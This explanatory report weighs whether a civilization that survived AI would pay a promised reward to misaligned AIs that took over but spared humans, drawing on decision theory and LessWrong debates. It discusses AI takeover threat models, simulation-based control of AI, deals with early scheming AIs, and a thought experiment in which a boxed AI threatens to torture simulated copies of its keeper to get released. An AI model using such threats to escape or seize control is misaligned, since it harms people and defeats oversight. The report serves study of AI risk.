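# Would a Civilization That Survived AI Keep Its Promise to Reward AIs That Spared Humans?

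## The proposed bargain and the payment it depends on

Researchers who study AI risk call a system *aligned* if it pursues what the humans it serves would want on reflection, and *misaligned* if it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A misaligned AI that became much more capable than people might take control of the world and then kill everyone, because humans were in its way or because it had another use for the planet. Since at least 2007, a small group of writers has asked whether such an AI could have a selfish reason to leave people alone, and the reason they most often propose is a payment. If alignment had succeeded instead, humans and their aligned AIs would have come to control a large part of the universe. That *surviving civilization* could reward any misaligned AI that took power but left humans alive and free. This report calls such an AI *merciful*, and calls the promise,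 made now, to reward it the *pledge*.

The payer and the AI that spares real humans live in different histories. A *branch* is another way history went, or could have gone, from a shared past. Some of the writers accept the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, on which other branches physically exist, while others treat branches as possibilities that an AI has to weigh before it knows which one it is in. *Acausal trade* is an exchange between parties who cannot affect or contact each other, so each acts on its prediction of the other. Two civilizations too far apart to exchange signals could trade this way. Each would build a few of the monuments the other likes, because it predicts that the other will reciprocate only if it does.

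This kind of trade needs a *credible commitment*, a promise that the other side has good reason to believe. People can believe ordinary promises because courts may enforce them and because whoever breaks them risks losing reputation and future business. It is much less clear what would make the pledge to reward AIs credible.

### Where the idea came from

*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) describes a version of the bargain that Rolf Nelson proposed in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Nelson imagined two futures, one in which people build a friendly AI and one in which they release a rogue AI. He publicly promised that in the friendly future he would have the AI copy the rogue, place the copy in a simulation and switch it off if it destroyed humanity there. A real rogue that had read the promise could not tell whether it was the original or the copy, so it would have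 some reason to spare humanity. Turchin says the weak point is that the rogue may not believe that Nelson will have access to a friendly AI, that a friendly AI could model the rogue, or that anyone will build a friendly AI at all. These doubts all concern whether Nelson could keep his promise, and they do not include whether he would still want to once the danger was long past.

Nelson limited what humanity would give up in an "Open Promise" he drafted on the blog where he posted *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). The draft did not specify what was being promised. After superhuman AI arrived, people would ask an AI to look through all the promises they might usefully have made beforehand, pick the best one, and keep it. Keeping it should take no more than about 0.00001 of humanity's resources and should not require anyone to do anything Nelson found blatantly unethical. The promise also had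 to improve humanity's prospects by at least the same factor, for example by lowering the chance of destruction from 50% to just under 49.9995%. Nelson thought the strategy would probably fail, but that the stakes might justify an attempt.

Nelson relied on Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, which explains how a sufficiently advanced civilization could simulate minds that would never notice they were simulated. The civilization could fill in microscopic detail when somebody looked, instead of modeling every atom. Bostrom later briefly discussed a scheme like Nelson's in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name *anthropic capture*. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary, lists it among ways to control an AI. The AI thinks it might be in a simulation, so it tries to behave in ways the simulators would reward.

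The same reasoning can work against humans. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) retells Stuart Armstrong's thought experiment in which an AI locked in a box tells its keeper that it is running a million conscious copies of him. The AI says that all the copies are hearing the same message and that it will torture them unless he lets it out. The keeper must then consider how likely he is to be the original.

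### Matolcsi's terms

The most detailed version is Matolcsi (2024), *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September. It sets out a scheme that Matolcsi had previously heard only in pieces. Long after alignment has succeeded, the survivors spend a small fraction of their resources on simulating many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations have to be good enough to fool an AI that has only just become clever enough to take over its world. If computers can't run such convincing simulations, Matolcsi would use real planets under a false sky.

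In each simulation where a misaligned AI takes over, the survivors watch what it does next. To earn the reward, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to make this change before it makes itself much smarter or starts testing whether its world is real. If it does all this, the survivors reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes so long as it tortures no one. If it does not, they stop it and give it, at most, a server to run on.

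Matolcsi suggested a rough scale of rewards. The ten-planet reward shrinks in proportion to the number of people the AI kills while taking power, but an AI that leaves some human population permanently alive and free still earns two planets. An AI that also improves life on Earth, in ways that both its inhabitants and those giving the reward can accept, could earn another ten.

A real AI that has just taken over a real Earth cannot tell that it is not one of the test subjects. Let *s* be the probability it gives to being in such a simulation, and *p* the probability that the simulators pay as promised. Sparing humanity then wins ten planets with probability *s* × *p* and costs one planet with probability 1 − *s*. For an AI that values each planet equally, mercy is worth it when

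10 × *s* × *p* > 1 − *s*.

If payment is certain, the deal is worth taking whenever *s*, the AI's estimate of the chance that it is simulated, is above one in eleven. If the AI thinks it equally likely to be simulated or real, *p*, the chance of payment, has to be above 10%. If it puts only a 20% chance on being simulated, *p* has to be above 40%. Turchin, commenting under the post, supposed that an AI with no better information would put the chance of payment at 50% and still take the deal. At *s* = ½ he is right, because 50% is well above the required 10%.

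Matolcsi says the figure of ten planets is made up, and the survivors might have to offer much more. Leaving Earth habitable might slow down an AI that would otherwise turn the whole planet into a factory for space probes. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes permanently unreachable each year. Allowing for alien rivals who might also be expanding, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million. The survivors would have to offer clearly more than that, and he thinks they could give one part in ten million. An AI that cared only about its own survival would accept less, because it would value a guarantee against shutdown much more than an extra planet.

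Several readers thought the simulations were beside the point. Lucius Bushnaq observed that a victorious AI could run far more simulations of its own, in which ruthless AIs got their way. He thought the number of simulations cancels out, so what matters is how likely humans were to win and how much they would pay. Oliver Habryka called the simulations mostly a distraction from an ordinary acausal trade between branches. Matolcsi largely agreed for an ideally rational AI, but he kept the simulations because the first AI to take over might not reason that way, and might respond better to the thought that somebody could be watching. He also conceded that his title oversells the proposal, since nobody is bamboozled when people in lucky worlds pay to rescue people in unlucky ones.

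### Who would be owed

A surviving civilization could owe this payment to three quite different creditors.

One AI that could be owed payment is the one inside the payer's own simulation. Everything it has read about the pledge was copied in by the simulators, so it knows only as much about the promise as a real AI would. It would find out if they paid, but if they quietly ended the program, it would never learn that it had reason to complain. It could protest only if the simulators told it the truth and then refused to pay. Matolcsi thinks they would have duties to it whether or not it spared humans, because they made it and it might be sentient. He wants every such AI to end up satisfied that it was created.

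An AI in another branch is in a worse position. It actually took over and left the Earth alone, and nothing the survivors do can reach it. Payment would mean furthering its goals in the survivors' own universe. If it wanted paperclips (the stock example of a pointless goal in this literature), they would make paperclips. The AI may well have read the pledge, if someone published it before the branches split. But it can only predict whether anyone kept the pledge, and it can't complain to the survivors if they didn't.

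The third creditor is an *early misaligned AI*, too weak to take power, which could help humans now in return for payment later. It might reveal its real goals or work honestly on making its successors safe. This AI shares a history with the people who owe it, so they can make the promise directly and answer its questions. If they store it and later switch it back on, it could find out whether they had paid. Matolcsi favours paying such helpers too, in planets or even percentages of the universe. This is the closest case to an ordinary debt, and lawyers and engineers could help with it. But a good record of paying these helpers would be rather weak evidence that humans would pay an AI in another branch, because they would never have to face that AI if they broke their promise.

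### Soares's objections, and what he gave up

Matolcsi was answering Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Soares had argued that people should not expect decision theory, the study of rational choice, to save humanity from a misaligned AI. He argued that an AI that wants paperclips cooperates to get more paperclips, not out of fellow feeling for other reasoners. He gave little weight to the idea that the AI might be in a simulation, and he saw no particular reason to expect any simulators to reward kindness to humans rather than something else.

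In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares accepted that surviving branches could in principle pay, but asked whether they would have enough to pay with. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of survival need not think that humanity survives in 20% of the branches leading from today, because the outcome may already be nearly fixed without anyone knowing what it is. Suppose a doomed branch is 75 lucky quantum coin tosses away from success. The surviving branches then make up about one part in 4 × 10²², and everything their people own would not buy the doomed branch a single star. Matolcsi replied that the payers could have split off much earlier. Soares agreed that 75 tosses would very likely be enough if they happened fifty years earlier, since they would change who gets born. But he said that people in such distant branches would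 have many other doomed worlds to care about, and that rival bidders may offer the AI more.

Soares also worried that the survivors would have to guess which AIs had taken over elsewhere and what they wanted. If the guesses spread over a vast range of AIs that never existed, hardly any of the payment would go to a real AI's goals. Matolcsi proposed a bet, to be decided by a panel of judges, and while the two were working out the terms, Soares concluded that this argument was wrong. The survivors' guesses need not be so scattered. Even if they are, a real AI should accept the trade if the simulations are convincing and it cannot predict any difference between the values of real and simulated AIs. At least one commenter, dxu, thought Soares should not have conceded.

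Soares did not accept the whole proposal. He still thought it amounted to aliens buying the remains of humanity from the AI that conquered it, possibly for purposes humans would dislike. But he withdrew his suggestion that only a tiny share of these buyers would be honouring a bargain.

Soares guessed that the survivors would not *want* to keep the bargain. In his view, a single large universe would be over twice as much fun as a pair of small ones, and survivors who spent resources on paperclips would gain too little in return. Matolcsi found this baffling. Many people today think that saving the Earth in the worlds where alignment fails is obviously worth a few planets, and they could give these from their own share without asking anyone who disagreed. But they hold that view while they might still need saving, and survivors may not share it.

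### When the bill arrives

| When | Who acts | What it costs them | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any AI can take over | People who do not know how alignment will turn out | Next to nothing | A better chance of living through a takeover, if AIs believe the pledge |
| At the takeover, where alignment failed | The misaligned AI | One planet, perhaps some delay | Ten planets, if it is in a simulation and the simulators pay |
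| Long afterwards, where alignment succeeded | The surviving civilization | The simulations, plus ten planets for each merciful AI | Nothing that the payment itself causes |

The pledge has a problem economists call *time inconsistency*, in which a plan that is best when people make it is no longer best when they have to carry it out. It is like an insurance policy whose premium is due only after the policyholder learns that his house did not burn down.

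Matolcsi describes the problem in his own case. Today he fears for everyone he loves, and the trade looks obviously good. A million years after a happy outcome, he expects to be asked for ten valuable planets on the strength of an argument that no longer frightens him, and he worries that on careful reflection he will decide they are better used for something else. He called his commitment "just my current self yelling at my future self", though he expects he would honour it. Other commenters doubted that such a commitment could bind anyone, and decision theorists disagree about whether there is any reason to make a payment that causes no benefit.

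The easiest way for the civilization to break its promise is never to run the simulations. Until it runs them, its world contains no simulated AI that has relied on the promise, so there is no visible victim. There is also no deadline, so a civilization with billions of years ahead of it can postpone the project forever without ever deciding against it. It could also justify the delay on moral grounds, because simulating whole societies may mean creating people who suffer. Matolcsi himself would prefer to fill the simulations with actors or unconscious stand-ins. Where that is impossible, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had lived.

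Running the simulations and then keeping the planets is a more blatant default than never running them. By then, a particular AI has read the promise and rewritten its own mind at least partly because of it, and somebody has watched it do so. The survivors could hide the default from the AI, but hardly from themselves. This default also seems less likely, since few would build such an elaborate test without meaning to keep the promise, unless they ran the simulations for another purpose, such as studying history or finding out what misaligned AIs tend to want. The distinction hardly matters to an AI in another branch, which would get no paperclips in either case and would notice neither default.

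A young AI doing the calculation above would have to count both kinds of default. The chance that simulators will cheat lowers *p*, and the chance that survivors will never run the simulations lowers *s*. If *s* is zero, no increase in the reward can make up for it, because an AI certain that nobody will ever run the simulations knows that it is on the real Earth.

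## What three decision theories tell the payer

Suppose the survivors have won and now owe ten planets under an old pledge. Whether they have any reason to hand the planets over depends partly on what makes a choice rational, which decision theorists disagree about.

Invented numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Here *p* is the chance, as people see it beforehand, that alignment succeeds, and it equals 0.5. (In the AI's calculation above, *p* was the chance of payment.) The reward, *c*, is 10 planets. The chance that the pledge makes a misaligned AI spare people it would otherwise have killed, *q*, is 0.1. The value to humans of being spared, *B*, is 1,000 planets, which is how many they would give up for it. The example ignores the cost of the simulations and assumes the survivors have only one AI to pay.

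Before anyone knows how alignment will turn out, a policy of pledging and then paying is worth

(1 − *p*) × *q* × *B* − *p* × *c* = (0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000) − (0.5 × 10) = 50 − 5 = +45 planets.

Once the survivors know they have won, the first term drops out because they no longer need anyone's mercy. Giving the reward is now worth −10 planets, because the loss is certain rather than 50% likely.

### Paying for a ride

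Under both causal and evidential decision theory, the two best-known theories, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value, but the theories differ in how to calculate that value. A causal decision theorist asks how much good an act would cause, while an evidential decision theorist asks how good the news would be that she had done it, including anything the act is a sign of. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) trace the difference to a single term. If A is the act and K is the facts it cannot influence, such as a prediction somebody made yesterday, the causal sum weights each possible K by its probability, Pr(K), while the evidential sum uses Pr(K | A), the probability of K given that the agent does A.

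The two sums agree in most everyday choices. They also agree in Parfit's hitchhiker, a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, but there following either one gets the agent killed. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

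Once in the city, a causal agent has nothing more to gain by paying. An evidential agent already knows he is safe, so paying would be evidence only that he was $1,000 poorer. Both agents can work this out while still in the desert, so neither can honestly say he will pay, and the driver leaves him there.

An *updateless* agent gets the ride. It chooses a policy, a rule for what to do given each possible observation, before it takes account of what it has observed. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) credits the idea to a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai. The best policy for someone in the desert includes paying on arrival. As Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains, the agent's calculation does not change when it sees that it has reached the city.

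### Paying for a lost toss

Unlike the hitchhiker, who got to the city, a player who pays in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gets nothing. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can predict what anyone would do, tells the player that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the player $10,000, but only if it predicted that the player would pay on tails. The two will never meet again.

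Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth (0.5 × $10,000) − (0.5 × $100) = +$4,950. Once the coin lands tails, paying loses $100. According to the LessWrong wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theorists should both refuse, while updateless decision theorists should pay.

One of Nesov's readers thought that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays has to pay when the occasion comes. Another answered that the coin had already landed, so paying $100 would not improve the chance of getting $10,000. A third offered a more realistic case. Two raffle tickets are left, and one of them wins $10,000. While you are out, your friend Bob buys one for you for $100. The ticket loses, and he asks you to pay him back. Most people would probably pay Bob. But another reader pointed out that you have a long friendship with Bob to protect, which gives even a causal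 decision theorist a reason to pay him. A surviving civilization has no such friendship with an AI in another branch.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent problem that needs no perfect predictor. Alice receives a high or low card and may show it. Showing a low card would help her, but if she always shows low cards, hiding a card will reveal that it is high. An updateless Alice therefore hides her low cards too, accepting a loss on those hands to protect herself when her card is high.

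The pledge is much closer to the counterfactual mugging than to the hitchhiker's debt. In the hitchhiker problem, the sacrifice comes after the benefit, according to the LessWrong wiki's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*. But the survivors never had the benefit, because alignment succeeded in their history and no AI ever had to decide whether to spare them. They are like the player who is asked for $100 after the coin lands tails.

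This matters because under some theories an agent would pay the driver but might not pay an AI in another branch. Arbital describes a *timeless* agent, which considers what would have happened if its reasoning had come out differently, but also takes account of what it has seen. It pays the driver because, if its reasoning had led it to refuse, it would have died in the desert. A surviving civilization can't make that argument, because it would still have won and kept the ten planets if its reasoning had led it to refuse. The LessWrong wiki says that the timeless answer to counterfactual mugging "seems undefined".

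A debt to an early misaligned AI could be much more like the hitchhiker's. If that AI's help made alignment succeed, and it helped because it foresaw that humans would pay, then the survivors owe their position to being people who pay. The argument that the hitchhiker should pay would apply to them almost unchanged.

The pledge also differs from Nesov's case in who benefits. He stipulated that the coin comes up tails in nearly all branches of a many-worlds universe, so practically nobody collects the $10,000. But if the branches where AI took over physically exist, real people in them gain from being spared. A causal decision theorist will still refuse to pay for their sake, because nothing the survivors do can affect those people, but an evidential decision theorist might pay.

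### When the policy is worth having

An updateless civilization does not automatically pay. It pays only if the policy looked good beforehand, and that depends heavily on *B*. Setting the sum above to zero gives the break-even value:

*B* = (*p* × *c*) / ((1 − *p*) × *q*) = 5 / 0.05 = 100 planets.

Anyone who values being spared at more than 100 planets should want the policy, given these odds, and anyone who values it at less should not. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, might set *B* at about 1, on the grounds that a living Earth is one good planet among the vast number that people could settle. For her the policy is worth 0.05 − 5 = −4.95 planets. She would reject it before the outcome is known, so she has no earlier policy to be faithful to afterwards. (Why people value being spared so differently is a moral question, and decision theory can't settle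 it.)

The odds of winning matter as well, because people who expect to lose seldom expect to pay.

| Chance that alignment succeeds | Break-even *B*, in planets | Value of the policy if *B* = 1,000 | Value of the policy if *B* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | +89 | −0.91 |
| 50% | 100 | +45 | −4.95 |
| 90% | 900 | +1 | −8.99 |

When *B* is 1, the total utilitarian would want the policy only if she put the chance of winning below about 1%. Even if the pledge were certain to change the AI's mind, she would have to put the chance of winning below one in eleven.

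These sums assume that whether the AI spares humans depends on whether the survivors would keep their promise. Suppose instead that it depends only on whether somebody published a pledge, because the AI cannot tell honest pledgers from dishonest ones. Then the best policy is to pledge and default, which is worth 50 planets beforehand, five more than keeping the promise. An updateless civilization would choose it. Nesov rules out the equivalent trick by making Omega a perfect predictor. But a misaligned AI would have to predict the behaviour of a civilization that does not exist in its own branch, perhaps millions of years after the branches split.

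If *B* is 1,000, though, the AI would not have to predict very well. Honouring the pledge gives up an expected 5 planets, and each extra percentage point in the chance of mercy is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 5 planets. Keeping the promise is therefore worthwhile if the AI is more than one percentage point more likely to spare people who would keep it than people who would break it. If *B* is 100, the policy only breaks even, and only if the pledge's whole ten-point effect depends on the AI telling the two groups apart.

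The example also assumes that somebody could have worked out the sum in advance. *Embedded Agency* argues that updateless decision theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. This is one of several reasons to doubt that a real civilization would keep following its earlier policy.

### Binding the survivors in advance

A causal decision theorist alive today has no objection to the pledge, because publishing it now may cause an AI that later takes over to read it and act differently. She gets the same +45 as everyone else. She also knows that, by her theory, the survivors should keep the planets, so she should look for a way to force them to pay.

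Yudkowsky and Soares count this against causal theory, since under the theory its own followers should stop using it in future problems of this kind. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had done so, without the trouble and expense of binding. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept the inconsistency. They hold that it can be rational to want one's later self bound, and also rational for that later self to act differently if it is not bound.

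In a related defence, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if an agent does badly only because it can't bind itself, the fault lies in its situation and not in its theory of choice. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) objects that an agent who can bind itself faces a different problem, with more options, and that doing well in that problem doesn't justify a theory's advice in the original one. That seems right about theories, but it is still good news for the people making the pledge that a causal payer can be trusted if bound, because they may be able to bind their descendants even if they can't choose the philosophy those descendants hold.

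They would have to supply it early. Meacham describes a problem in which someone makes a prediction about an agent before the agent is born. Even if the agent can bind itself, it is too late to influence the prediction, so a causal theorist sees no point in binding. A civilization that thinks of binding itself only after it has won is in much the same position, because it can no longer reach the AIs it might have influenced.

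A causal payer might have one other reason to pay. A misaligned AI might simulate survivors to predict what they would do, and the simulated survivors might be unable to tell that they were simulated. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether causal theory can recover the policy that was best beforehand if agents change their beliefs about where they are. Suppose in the example that a simulated civilization's decision settles whether the AI spares the real humans. Paying then causes a benefit worth 1,000 planets if the payer is simulated and gives up 10 if it is real. A causal decision theorist who cared about the humans outside would pay if she put the chance of being simulated above about 1%. The survivors would need to doubt that their world is real, as Matolcsi wants a young AI to do, but they would have had a very long time to investigate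 it.

### What paying would reveal about other civilizations

An evidential decision theorist refuses to pay Omega. She already knows that the coin came up tails, so paying would not be evidence of anything good. The survivors also know how their own history went, but they may not know how many other civilizations survived or what those civilizations do. Their own choice could be evidence about both.

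The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, two people who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects, since her choice can't affect her twin's and defecting brings an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. An evidential agent cooperates, because her own cooperation is very strong evidence that her twin cooperates too. Writers on acausal trade call this *evidential cooperation* when the twins are distant civilizations that think alike.

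Suppose that for each surviving civilization there really is another branch where a misaligned AI took over, and that the survivors think so alike that either all of them pay or none do. One survivor's decision to pay is then evidence about what happens in every pair of branches. Each pair loses 10 planets to the reward and gains a 10% chance that the AI spares humans, which is worth 1,000 planets, so the net gain is 100 − 10 = +90. That is +45 per branch, the same as the updateless sum, even though the evidential payer knows she is in a surviving branch.

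She gets this result only if the other branches exist and she cares about the people in them. If the branches are mere possibilities, nobody in them exists to benefit, and paying is worth −10. It is also worth −10 if she cares only about her own civilization. Paying can still be worthwhile when the civilizations resemble each other less, provided there are many of them. If there are a thousand such pairs, a decision to pay raises her estimate of the share of survivors who pay by one percentage point, and mercy rises in step with that share, the expected gain is about 0.01 × 1,000 × 90 = 900 planets, far more than the 10 she gives up.

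The most explicit use of evidential cooperation as a reason to keep promises to AIs is in a footnote to *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025), which discusses payments to early misaligned AIs. The paper lists things that might make human promises credible, including that it may be rational for humans to keep their word for the sake of acausal trade. It suggests that being a civilization that breaks its promises "would decorrelate us from civilisations that do uphold their promises", and would discourage such civilizations from trading with us.

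A reader replied on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that it is not clear how a civilization could make its choice independent of the choices of others like it. If it breaks its promises to early AIs, it should conclude that civilizations in similar situations probably break theirs too. The reader added that this is bad news only if promise-keeping in other universes makes early AIs there more willing to trade, but was not sure that it does.

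The reader seems to be right about correlation. In the twin case, a player who defects is still like her twin, so she learns that her twin defects too. But the second half of the footnote does not depend on the first. If distant civilizations can predict which others will keep their promises, and trade only with those, a promise-breaker loses that trade. The reader's doubt about whether AIs respond is more serious for the pledge, because it concerns *q*. If no AI is more merciful because survivors elsewhere pay, the news that all survivors pay means only that each is ten planets poorer.

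It also matters how similar the other civilizations are. Stastny and colleagues think evidential cooperation between an early AI and mature aliens is ruled out because their decisions are too different. By the same reasoning, the survivors should probably look for evidence only about other civilizations that have won and remember a pledge, not about everyone who has ever made a promise.

An older objection is that the evidential payer is fooling herself. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential theory recommends an irrational policy of managing the news, like an ostrich with its head in the sand. Isaacs and Levinstein support him with a case in which kidnappers toss a coin to decide whether to free or torture a man called John. A light in his cell flashes red with 90% probability if he is to be tortured and 10% if he is to go free. The kidnappers run two rounds and erase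 his memory after each. When John sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light flash red in any later round, whatever the result of the toss.

If John never pays and sees red, he should be 90% sure of torture. If he always pays, he knows that a red light may be uninformative, so his estimate falls to between 50% and 90%. Under evidential theory, he should therefore pay, even though the coin has already landed and paying only makes the light less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that their argument fails on one disputed view of how people should reason when they don't know what time it is, but it is still hard to think that John should pay.

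A civilization that gives up ten planets to think better of strangers is perhaps not in John's position, if the strangers are going through the same reasoning. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defends *functional decision theory*, a close relative of updateless theory, in which an agent considers what would follow if its method of deciding gave a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators working on the same sum on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if the correct answer were different, both displays would be different. John's coin is not calculating anything, so under functional theory he should keep his dollar. Other survivors deciding whether to pay may well be doing the same calculation as the payer. It is much harder to say whether creatures who evolved separately, or drifted apart for a million years, would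 follow the same reasoning.

### Intending to drink the toxin

Academic philosophers came to similar ideas through a puzzle about intentions. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a poison that would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He'll pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the poison to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you would drink it.

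At midnight you already know that by the afternoon you'll either have the money or not, and that either way you'll have no reason to make yourself ill. If you expect to change your mind, you don't intend to drink. The contract forbids ways around this, such as hiring a hypnotist or signing away your fortune if you fail to drink. Kavka concludes that intentions depend on reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence, and that nobody can form an intention just because having it would be profitable.

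People who make the pledge today have a similar problem. They have a strong reason to intend to pay, since a predicted intention may save their lives, but they may foresee having no reason to pay when the time comes. If Kavka is right, good will and a solemn declaration might not be enough to make them intend to pay. The scanner would pick up doubts like Matolcsi's fear that on careful reflection he would find a better use for ten planets.

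Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thought that a rational person could intend to drink the toxin and then drink it. He judged ways of deliberating by whether they make a person's life go best, and he thought that forming intentions and acting on them often does. But he held that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect that doing so will leave your life worse than if you had never formed it. Paying the driver passes this test, and so does drinking the toxin, because a million dollars and a day of illness are better than neither.

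The pledge fails Gauthier's test. Survivors who pay are ten planets worse off than if nobody had ever made the promise, since they would have won anyway. They are like someone whose threat has failed to deter and who would gain nothing by carrying it out. The pledge could pass only if the survivors counted what happens to people in other branches as part of how well things go for them. Gauthier's theory is often mentioned alongside updatelessness and agrees with it about the toxin and the hitchhiker, but the two give opposite answers on whether the survivors should pay. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects Gauthier's argument even for the toxin, denying that a rational intention to drink makes drinking rational.

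Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice*, published in 1990, is more favourable to the AI. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan available at the start and carries it through, even when a later step looks unattractive on its own. If *B* is 1,000, the best plan is to pledge and pay, so the survivors should pay. But resolute choice gives them no reason to pay if their ancestors never adopted a plan.

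Meacham's own proposal, *cohesive decision theory*, removes that requirement. It tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the start, whether or not it thought of doing so. Each complete strategy, CS, gets the value

CoEU(CS) = Σ *ic*(*w* : CS) × *iu*(*w*),

where the sum runs over every way the world could be, *w*. The function *ic* gives the agent's initial degree of belief in *w*, supposing that it follows the strategy, and *iu* gives the value it initially put on *w*. The agent then takes whatever act the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. It needs no willpower, foresight or earlier promise. Someone offered the toxin would gladly have bound herself to drink it, so she should drink. In the worked example, strategies that include paying score 45 planets more than having no pledge at all, so the survivors should pay.

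This comes very close to updatelessness. It implies that the survivors should pay even if nobody had promised anything, provided the AIs could have predicted the payment. It would also suit Nelson's "Open Promise", which left the choice of promise to a later AI.

The answer then depends on whose values the survivors use. Meacham gives a second version of his rule that keeps the initial beliefs but uses the agent's present values. Suppose that people valued being spared at 1,000 planets before the danger passed, and that their descendants, on reflection, value it at 1. Under the first version, the descendants should pay because the policy is worth +45 by the old values, but under the second they should refuse because it is worth −4.95 by their own.

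The initial beliefs are just as open to dispute. Meacham considers using the agent's first actual beliefs, but prefers the beliefs it ought to have with no evidence. If those put the chance of winning at 99%, the break-even *B* rises to 9,900 planets and the survivors can keep their ten. A civilization also has no single starting point, since the people who make the pledge are not the people who owe the payment. For such cases, Meacham sketches a "global" version, which assigns a strategy to every possible agent at once and requires each to follow its own. Under that rule, the survivors would pay as members of a group that includes the people who made the pledge, even if the survivors themselves had never agreed to it.

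## Whether a civilization that has won would still follow its earlier policy

Every theory on which the survivors should honour an old policy is based on what looked best before anyone knew how alignment would turn out. To act on such a theory, the survivors would have to care about that. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi and his readers argued about whether the survivors would.

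### A vow to a richer self

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised Matolcsi not to commit to the scheme. He thought people should promise only to think carefully about the argument after superhuman AI had arrived, and to carry out the scheme if it still seemed good. Wei Dai, whose 2009 proposal led to updateless decision theory, doubted that a stronger promise was possible, because he couldn't think of anything anyone could do today that would bind people after superhuman AI arrived.

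Matolcsi wanted a stronger promise because he feared that his future self, once safe, would "decide that he is a total utilitarian after all". Wei Dai compared him to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever has lots of it, then ignores the vow as an adult.

This seems right about vows. If the adult has no other reason to buy comics, having once sworn to buy them doesn't give him one. But the comparison is less fair to what Matolcsi was asking for. The child wanted the comics for himself, and once he has grown up nobody is left to enjoy them, whereas if there really are branches where AI took over, the people in them want to live as much as anyone does. If the child had instead vowed to look after his little brother, the adult might well do it, but mostly for his brother's sake, which would have been a reason even without the vow.

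Matolcsi replied that people would usually keep a childhood vow if it were cheap enough. He imagined a child solemnly promising to spend one hundred-millionth of a future fortune on action figures. If the child became a billionaire, he would owe ten dollars' worth and might happily buy them. Another commenter, Ben Pace, had known a few adults who made such commitments to themselves, but he wouldn't believe most people who said they would follow through.

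Wei Dai gave two reasons why survivors might be less obliging than the billionaire. First, the billionaire may buy the toys because he is unsure whether he owes something to the child he was, and people in the far future probably won't share that doubt. Second, he has little else to do with ten dollars. People today value each doubling of their wealth about equally, partly because they use up the best ways to spend money, but total utilitarians would not run out of uses for planets. At ten billion people per planet, a reward of ten planets would displace a hundred billion lives, however many other planets the utilitarians owned.

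The first of these reasons is only a guess about future people's opinions. The second is stronger, at least for survivors who value planets that way. Survivors can easily act on a weak reason when it requires giving up little, but they still need a reason, and Matolcsi's reply does not include one.

### Worlds that never happened

Anthony DiGiovanni, a critic of updatelessness, agreed with Wei Dai about vows but asked how Wei Dai could then endorse updateless decision theory, since it also requires a later self to follow a policy that no longer serves it. Wei Dai answered that he no longer fully endorsed the theory. He still thought it better than any other specific approach he knew, but it had many open problems and somebody might eventually replace it. If his future self followed something like it, he said, it would be because he thought it correct, not because he had committed to it earlier.

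This is consistent, but it means the pledge would make little difference. Wei Dai's survivors would reward the AIs if they concluded from the best philosophy of their own time that they should, whether or not anyone had promised to.

DiGiovanni doubts that good philosophy would lead the survivors to follow their earlier policy. He cares only about the real world. He thinks the usual argument for acting as if one cared about worlds that don't exist relies on *diachronic norms*, rules of rationality that tie a person's choices at one time to her choices at another, and he finds no independent reason to accept such rules. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* applies this view to the counterfactual mugging. Someone who can commit to paying before the coin lands should do so, but someone "born into" the problem should keep the money, because the world where the coin fell the other way does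 not exist. Nearly all survivors a million years from now would likewise have been born into their situation.

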